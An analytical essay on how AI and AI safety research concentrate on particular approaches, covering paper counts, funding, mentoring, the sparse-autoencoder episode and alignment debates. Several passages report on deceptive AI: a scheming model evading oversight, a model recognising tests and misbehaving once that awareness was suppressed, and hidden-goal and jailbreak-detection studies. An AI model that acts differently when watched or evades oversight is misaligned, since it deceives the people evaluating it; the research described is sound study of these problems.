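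Most experts also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

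These scores should make us more sceptical of experts who call something unlikely, including the 76% in AAAI's survey, but they don't show that the 76% were wrong. Todd scored dated predictions about outcomes such as benchmarks and revenue, while AAAI asked about AGI and set no date. The scores also cover only eighteen months, when progress was fast. Anyone who always predicts fast progress would have done well in that period but badly in the late 1980s.

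Patel's change of mind is more informative in one respect, because he had spent years asking researchers what language models lacked. In November 2026 he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, so his argument depends on other fields being more like mathematics than his critics think. AI research is a better candidate than most, because experiments on models give fairly quick results.

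Neither Todd nor Patel shows that scaling alone was enough. Todd credits four sources of progress: training on more text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computation when they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked about scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques", which then mostly meant training larger models on more text. The 83% who thought scaling up those techniques would not solve every important problem may have been right. Nobody can tell, because researchers added new techniques before finding out how far the old ones would go.

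AAAI's respondents took a bigger risk of being wrong. By early 2025, companies had already released models that used reinforcement learning to reason at length, so "current approaches" included most of what has worked since. If AI reaches human level through improved versions of these methods, people will argue about whether the improvements were large enough to count as a new approach.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high.

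Suppose a company doubles the computing power it uses for training over two years, while better methods make each operation nine times as productive. Matching its new model with the old methods would take 18 times the original computing power. A critic who expected little improvement from doubling the computing power would have been right about that, but would have badly underestimated the new model.

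Kaplan's account doesn't support the critics who wanted a different paradigm either, because the better methods were mostly improvements to deep learning. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new methods, so money for chips can speed up algorithmic progress as well as pay for larger models. On this account, the success came from a large, well-funded community working on one family of methods. The results therefore can't easily prove that deep learning deserved all the people and money it attracted, because those people and that money helped produce them.

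Good results from the dominant approach also don't prove that researchers joined it for good reasons, because people who copy each other are sometimes right. If NLP researchers had acted on their private opinions in 2022, many would have moved from scaling to linguistic structure and the neighbouring sciences. That would probably have been a poor way for most of them to build more capable AI, so career incentives may have led them to better choices than their own judgement would have. But companies were building the largest models and would have continued without them. A few hundred more academics working on other approaches would have slowed deep learning very little, and they might have found out whether those approaches deserved a larger share of the field's effort.

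## Which approaches does AI safety research concentrate on?

AI safety research has followed the rest of the field towards large language models. Most safety papers at the big conferences now examine the insides of models (interpretability), attack models to find their weaknesses, or train them to behave better. These three kinds of work made up 72% of safety papers in a 2026 count. The shares of interpretability and agent foundations have fallen since 2020, the latter to under 1%, although neither has fewer papers than it did then. These figures depend on what researchers count as safety. Under one broader definition, the most common kind of safety research deals with noisy data.

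### The main kinds of work

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for example by finding which signals correspond to recognisable concepts. Red-teamers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and robustness researchers try to make such attacks fail. Alignment training adjusts a model, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it does what its makers intend. Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or bad conduct, such as deceiving users. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Others develop methods for monitoring and restricting models. The field also includes agent foundations, its most theoretical branch, and technical governance, which deals with standards and policy.

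There is no agreed way to divide the field. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research by the stage at which it is useful, beginning with assessing risks and then specifying, building and verifying a system. Interpretability could help at several of these stages. A paper that uses interpretability to detect when a model is lying could count as interpretability or evaluation, so counting each paper under a single topic requires some arbitrary choices.

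### Safety papers at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language and three on AI ethics. They wanted to know whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, but their data also show how that research divides among approaches.

A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second round removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue and gave each remaining paper a main topic. This left 2,182 safety papers. They rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers for the first time. Multiplying the published percentages by each year's total gives these approximate counts:

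| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 (9%) | 90 (7%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell even though its number of papers grew about 22-fold. It also rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of all papers at the conferences, so researchers were not abandoning it. Agent foundations had about six papers a year throughout, or 37 over the six years, so Silva and Oduro's statement that it "almost disappeared" is true only of its share of safety papers. Its fraction of all conference papers fell too, because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

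The 2020 percentages are sensitive to how papers are grouped, because moving three papers from one group to another changes each group's share by nine points. Even so, the fall in interpretability's share would disappear only if eight of the 19 interpretability papers belonged in other groups. The totals for the whole period mostly reflect recent work, since 85% of the safety papers date from 2024 or 2025.

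The rise from 18% to 60% is harder to interpret because Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models and agents as safety, but attacks on narrow image-recognition models as reliability. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore appear to be new to safety. Some of the rise probably comes from researchers doing the same kind of work on newer models.

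The group is also very mixed. About a third of its papers over the six years are on alignment training, which Silva and Oduro classify as "capability control". They describe the change as a move from understanding models to attacking or constraining them, but teaching a model to follow instructions more helpfully does not obviously constrain it.

To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro had a second language model from a different family label a sample of the papers. The two models agreed on the topic group for 85% of them. One of the researchers reviewed disagreements about several other labels, but not about topics. Errors on this scale could not have produced the main shifts, but they could easily distort a category as small as agent foundations.

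Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or monitoring and restricting untrusted models. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field publicly cites to justify its work are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. This goes too far, because they classified papers by topic rather than purpose. An interpretability researcher may be looking for ways to detect a scheming model without mentioning this in the abstract. The study also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some evaluations would appear.

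### Work outside the conferences

Arb Research publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety that covers much of this missing work. For the 2025 edition, its reviewers processed every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum website and a year of Twitter posts, then sorted about 800 links into research agendas. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025), one part of the review, lists 13 papers on testing whether models can act autonomously and six on testing for knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations at ten conferences over six years, so conference counts probably understate this kind of work badly.

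Staff numbers are even more lopsided than paper counts. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on "iterative alignment", repeatedly adjusting models to improve their output. Most of the industry funds this work, and at most laboratories the teams that prepare models for release do it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between two and 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Even the top of that range is less than a twentieth of the figure for iterative alignment.

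*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field has about 600 full-time equivalents, up from 300 in 2022. If that total included all 500 people working on iterative alignment, only about 100 would be left for everything else. Arb Research's count probably includes many engineers who tune commercial chatbots, most of whom the growth analysis leaves out. Iterative alignment is therefore either the large majority of safety work or largely ordinary product development, depending on whether those engineers count as safety researchers.

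Machine learning conferences miss much of the work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 45 organisations doing non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, and estimates that this work grew from 100 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 500 in 2025. That would be nearly half of the field's staff, yet technical governance and policy accounted for only 1.3% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. People who work on policy have less reason to submit papers to NeurIPS.

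Research agendas can also be grouped by the problem they address. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address corrigibility, the problem of making an AI system accept being corrected or shut down. An agenda may involve two people or several hundred, so these counts are a better measure of the variety of ideas than of effort.

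Arb Research's counts are best treated as rough, because its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and, by their own account, mostly captured work that is already easy to write up as a paper. A reader commenting on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* (2025) reported that one entry had working links to three outputs but gave them titles that appeared to be invented, and also listed a critique that did not seem to exist. The reader suspected that a language model had written these details and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

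### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research at five AI companies and six American universities. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities.

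The companies' choices disproportionately influence other researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 12% of the universities'.

Neither the companies nor the universities published much about what happens once people are using a model. Strauss and colleagues searched for terms linked to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other areas where deployed models could do harm, and found them in only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted eight company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, and six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion.

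A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, so the true numbers must be somewhat higher. Companies may also study their products without publishing the results, since they have records of how people use their models that outside researchers mostly lack. The figures are therefore better evidence of a gap in public knowledge than of a gap in what companies know.

### What counts as safety

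*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review with a broader definition, reached very different results. It searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following references from influential work, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example by training a classifier that still works when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system interfering with its own reward signal.

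Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety and is not mainly about existential risk. Their use of "robust" as a search term made this result more likely, because statisticians and engineers have long used the word for methods that tolerate bad data. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI, so many of the researchers evidently thought of their work as safety research.

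| Study | What it counts as safety | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Interpretability |
| Strauss and colleagues | Making generative AI safer or more reliable, before or after release | Alignment and testing, at companies |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Work on AI with safety as a stated motive | Noise and outliers |
| Arb Research | Technical work to stop future AI having large unintended bad effects | Iterative alignment, by staff |

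Silva and Oduro would class most research on noise and outliers as reliability, so the biggest topic in one review barely features in another. They also measured how much definitions matter by comparing their labels with those from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which defines safety broadly. Of the 1,882 papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro labelled 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The labels matched far more often for ethics papers (81%).

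Even the narrower word "alignment" has several meanings, of which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three. Under the first, a model is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users want; under the second, if using it doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends; and under the third, if it isn't working towards outcomes that people would not want, such as an AI takeover.

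A model can be aligned in one sense and not in another. A recommendation system that maximises clicks does what its developers asked but may make people addicted or more polarised. Reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable and limits misinformation. But someone worried about AI takeover may object if the change also helps the model understand its own situation, because a scheming model could use that understanding to evade oversight.

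Jha, Svarc and Bagiński accept that some projects serve more than one aim. Filtering training data, for example, may help prevent both takeover and social harm without making a model much less useful. They don't measure how often the aims conflict, so their examples show only that conflict is possible. But their distinction is a good reason to be cautious about the 398 papers that Silva and Oduro classify as alignment training. A funder who wanted to prevent a takeover would probably overestimate the amount of relevant research by counting all 398 as progress, although most could reasonably count for a funder who wanted more reliable chatbots.

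### The division between safety and ethics

Researchers who work on bias, privacy and accountability have their own community and usually call their subject AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences, labelling each author by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links connected two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The figure would have been roughly half if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to community. Co-authorship links don't show whose work researchers cite, so researchers may still read the other community's work.

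The 83.1% figure also does not seem to reflect a large middle group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, though a single paper with keywords from both lists was enough for that. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own community. Those shares imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1%, stayed within a community. This calculation works only with two groups, so they apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

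Their other measurements suggest a milder separation. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Many of these papers mentioned the other field in passing, but 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never referred to it.

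Disengagement on this scale is less serious than it sounds, because most papers in any field ignore most neighbouring fields. Someone who writes about a new way to find concepts inside a model has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Open hostility was rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 papers that rejected the other field's concerns and 59 that tried to connect the two. The connecting papers were often about whose values an AI system should follow, a question neither field can easily avoid. None of the 59 dealt with technical robustness, which was a topic in about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

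The division between safety and ethics research affects what safety researchers treat as harm. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These differences are partly due to Silva and Oduro's definitions, which normally count research on social bias as ethics, so they also examined the papers' wording. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

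This was true even when a safety measure had caused the harm. Silva and Oduro point to studies which found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, worked badly for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These studies were presented as ethics research, but most appeared at general AI and language conferences. Safety researchers also publish there, so they could have come across the studies without attending an ethics conference.

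## What draws safety researchers to the same approaches?

Safety researchers tend to converge on work that gives quick, measurable results, and most seem to think it is the most promising work available. Funders, employers and mentors also encourage this, though it is hard to say how much, because they often share the views of the researchers they support. The clearest case is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding concepts inside a model, which became the largest focus of interpretability research during 2024. Many researchers took it up before anyone had shown it was useful. Some of its strongest supporters then tested it, published disappointing results and moved to other work.

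### Money and jobs

Safety groups outside the companies depend on a small number of donors. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if nobody can trust them, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

A shortage of independent funders hurts unusual projects more than popular ones. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of supporting a popular project and a 20% chance of supporting an unusual one. If five funders decide independently, the popular project has a 99.8% chance of getting support from at least one, and the unusual project has a 67% chance. If the five always agree because they ask the same advisers, the chances fall to 70% and 20%. That cuts the popular project's chance by less than a third and the unusual project's by more than two-thirds.

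A large funder can also support work that few researchers do. Redwood's speciality was one of several topics that together made up only 1.3% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, so the grant to Redwood probably made the field more varied.

Grants may influence what people think their colleagues believe. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but guessed that other members would put AI risk near the top. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that these guesses were closer to the distribution of funding than to members' actual opinions. Grants could also distort safety researchers' beliefs about which approaches their colleagues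 favor, although this survey covered only causes.

Much of the new money comes from AI companies. Anthropic, now a public company, has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand. Stan estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year. Most of that would presumably go to causes other than technical safety, since that field had only about 600 full-time staff in 2025.

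Thousands of employees donating separately could support more varied work than one foundation does. But many know safety research mainly through their own company, so they may favour similar projects. Their wealth also rises and falls together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that older donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, are heavily exposed to AI as well. A crash in AI shares could therefore hurt independent groups and company safety teams at once.

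Companies probably affect the choice of approach more through hiring. Arb Research counted 500 or more people in iterative alignment, most of them paid by companies, whereas agent foundations has few employers of any kind. A newcomer who wants a secure job has good reason to learn to train and test language models. These staff numbers don't measure how many people would have chosen the same work anyway.

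### Mentors and short projects

Many people enter the field through programmes that pair them with an experienced researcher for a few months. One of the best known is MATS, where Neel Nanda, head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has mentored many newcomers. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that MATS takes people from no experience to conference papers within months. That timetable suits projects that use existing tools and have a supervisor who already knows what a good result looks like.

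Mentors tend to offer projects close to their own work. In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme then produced an improved version (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). This was a sensible project for a fellow, who could easily consult the method's inventors. But if most fellows build on their mentors' methods, a programme with a few popular mentors will add many people to a few methods.

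Interpretability also attracts people without much help from employers. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it was "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so interesting that technical people can't leave it alone. Newcomers need little computing power and have good tutorials to learn from. Nanda also thinks that interpretability researchers market their work better than most safety researchers do, and that the resulting enthusiasm leads to a poor division of effort. But some people drawn to interpretability would not otherwise have worked on safety, so they were not diverted from other approaches.

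Publishing adds the usual pressure to produce something new before the next deadline. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that this suits safety research badly, because a method that works 99.9% of the time makes a good paper but could still allow a catastrophe. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny, and new papers usually appear before anyone has had time to replicate their results.

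Measurability may matter more as AI systems do more of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and violations of privacy, and Claude found improvements for all ten. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that success in alignment research is much harder to measure than these common failures. If companies can automate only the work that has a benchmark, safety research could become much more concentrated without any researcher changing their mind.

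### What researchers thought in 2024

AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Most were under 30, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most respondents did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

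Yet the same people were keenest on two well-established approaches, evaluations and interpretability. They were less keen on methods for training models to behave well, less still on plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, and least keen on theoretical work. As in AAAI's survey, these answers don't contradict each other.

Respondents also guessed their colleagues' ranking of approaches accurately. This counts against pluralistic ignorance as an explanation for the neglect of theory, since there was no hidden majority of theorists who each thought they were alone. But respondents wrongly thought that most colleagues expected AGI within five years, and that most saw safety and capabilities work as incompatible. They also underestimated support for a more multidisciplinary field, which more than 55% favored. Some researchers may therefore have kept to familiar subjects because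 they underestimated how receptive their colleagues would be to others.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. They see this as a reason to fund neglected approaches. AE Studio works on such approaches, so it has a stake in this conclusion, and the rankings alone can't show why respondents preferred certain approaches. The respondents were volunteers from one forum, and the field has grown and changed a lot since the survey. Still, the survey suggests that in 2024 most safety researchers sincerely preferred the popular approaches. By contrast, most of the language researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues thought their field paid too much attention to scale.

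### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each stage of its calculations, a language model represents a fragment of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers hoped to match each number, or neuron, with a concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and that these directions overlap.

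A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It has a large dictionary of possible concepts, each with a direction dᵢ of length 1. Given the activations x, it gives each concept a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive, and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σfᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant. In the basic version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ

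The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the use of concepts, and λ sets the size of the penalty, which drives most strengths to zero. A researcher can then look at the few active concepts, check which texts activate each one, and guess what it means. The method's great attraction is that nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

The penalty on concept strength can also distort the concepts. Suppose the word "elephant" activates two perpendicular directions, one for elephants and one for words that begin with E, each at strength 1. Using both concepts incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the autoencoder instead points its elephant concept halfway between the two directions, that concept alone rebuilds the same activations perfectly at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Training favors this solution because its penalty is lower. The other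 concept then comes to mean "begins with E but isn't the word elephant", an example from Wiblin's summary. So an autoencoder can rebuild activations more accurately and with a lower penalty while its concepts become less useful.

### Why so many people worked on them

Teams at Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso recounts how Anthropic later briefly released a version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up the model's concept for it. The essay attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and many young mentees.

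The method also offered a steady supply of manageable projects. Researchers could change the design and show that the new version rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of concepts, or equally well with fewer. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented such an improvement at NeurIPS in 2024. The paper came from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team at one point described its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. The team later released a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, which anyone could study without paying to train their own.

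Some researchers expressed doubts while the method was still popular. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual way of reporting scores made this loss look small. A researcher at OpenAI largely agreed, and Nanda replied that nobody really knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality. Prominent people were disagreeing in public, so fear of speaking out can't explain much of the method's popularity.

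### The tests that disappointed

Google DeepMind's team eventually tried the method on a practical problem, detecting when a user is asking for something harmful. A far simpler alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

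Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 requests of a different type. Some of the new requests used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Others looked dangerous but were innocent, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful-sounding request in capital letters. The team expected the autoencoder to do well on the new requests because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

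The linear probes were almost perfect on the new requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder concept could not learn the training examples. One that used about 20 concepts learned them but did clearly worse on the new requests. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

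The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as requests that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which probably also helped the probes. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well, and that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even under difficult conditions that should have favoured them. The two lead researchers, who did this work under Nanda at MATS, write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising early results had repeatedly misled them. They report that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a good alternative.

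Other tests raised doubts about whether the concepts were real. Garriga-Alonso describes a 2025 study in which autoencoders and automatic labelling seemed to work about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, though the labelling may have been at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

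Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In a competition at Anthropic to discover a model's secret goal, the teams that had them won. Probes are little help with that task because they need labeled examples, and researchers can't label examples of a goal they haven't thought of.

### Herding or healthy correction?

In 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team would deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders. They speculated that the field had put too much effort into the method, though they did not call it useless. By the end of the year the team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering models, and was advising others to choose practical problems and start with the simplest tools. Another group, led by Lee Sharkey, had moved away from sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons and begun breaking down a model's weights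 instead of its activations.

The original enthusiasm was partly a reasonable gamble. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of being worth 30 ordinary projects and is otherwise worth nothing. On average it is worth three ordinary projects, so a large investment makes sense even though the method will probably fail. Smith and colleagues defend the field's investment in roughly this way, since a method that made models easy to read would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability.

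Incentives explain the delay in testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks better than they explain the initial interest in them. Improving an accepted score was a safer project than asking whether the score was meaningful. Linear probes were well known and easy to run, so researchers could have compared them with autoencoders much earlier. Yet in February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* still noted "surprisingly few negative results" about the method's practical value. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team learned little about its central question in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, and would have progressed faster if it had measured success on practical tasks.

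The correction came fairly quickly, about a year and a half after Anthropic's paper. People who had invested a lot in the method led the correction, and they could publish a negative result at ICML. Bao and colleagues found that established machine learning teams were slow to adopt deep learning, but changing direction was easier here because a researcher who knows how to work with a model's activations can switch from autoencoders to probes in weeks. The case is weaker evidence that safety researchers would abandon an approach if they had to learn very different skills.

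Some of the retreat from autoencoders may also have been herding. Garriga-Alonso reports hearing from colleagues that autoencoders simply don't work, and considers this an overcorrection that followed the DeepMind announcement. However, the DeepMind team published its experiments along with its decision, so others could judge the evidence instead of copying the decision. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing new versions of autoencoders in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called the method a valuable tool.

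More seriously, the field may have misread the evidence that led it to autoencoders. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the case for superposition rested on one example, a group of neurons in an image model that Cammarata and Anthropic's Chris Olah found in 2019. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted it, and knows of no other published example of the right kind. In early checks of a modern language model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job (counting positive and negative signals separately). If this is right, many researchers spent years building tools to separate concepts that were already mostly separate. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

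Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). It used to aim mainly at breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how the parts interact. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. The company also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

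These are good reasons for two leading teams to have moved in a similar direction, and neither team needed to copy the other. They also reflect an employer's needs, since a company with a misbehaving product needs an explanation quickly, whatever it thinks of the long-term project. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time people already worked on this pragmatic kind of interpretability. If Cammarata is right that networks are easier to understand than the field thought, companies may have cut back on the ambitious version at a bad time.

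### Easy problems and hard ones

Some critics think that the field of AI safety chooses problems because it can make progress on them, and neglects the decisive ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre for agent foundations, made this argument in 2022. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to a much wider range of situations, but the training that made it behave well will not carry over. He therefore thinks that a plan to train AI systems to be truthful, for example, is little help unless it explains why they would stay truthful after that change.

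Soares reviewed more than a dozen research plans and concluded that most of the field's working hours went to other problems. Soares thought many newcomers were studying some feature of current models and calling it alignment, and that the result would be "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard. Interpretability was an exception and seemed to be getting the effort it deserved, but Soares complained that its researchers had fairly modest targets. Their later retreat from complete reverse-engineering presumably strengthens that complaint.

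Nanda partly agrees about the psychology. Most attempts in a young field fail, so people favour projects where they expect to make progress. This preference is herding if a researcher thinks a hard problem would be the better choice but avoids it because she needs papers. She may instead sincerely believe that a solvable problem is a better use of time than an important but hopeless one, which isn't herding.

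The main reply to Soares is that theory gave researchers few ways to find out they were wrong. Google DeepMind's team is sceptical of long projects with no milestones and gives an example of what researchers can learn from real models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Nobody could have discovered this by reasoning about ideal agents, and it corrected a false impression that might have reassured many people.

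Researchers can also create the failures they want to study by training small or isolated models to deceive or pursue hidden goals, then check which remedies work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso goes further and argues that alignment is much easier than people expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work.

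This reply works only if lessons from today's models still apply to much more capable ones, which Soares doubts. He also said in 2022 that his view did not predict much more advance warning, so good results on current models are weak evidence against it. Leike accepts that researchers are still working "on easy mode" while models are not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he is still very worried about future ones. So two of the people best placed to defend work on real models agree with Soares that the hardest part is still ahead.

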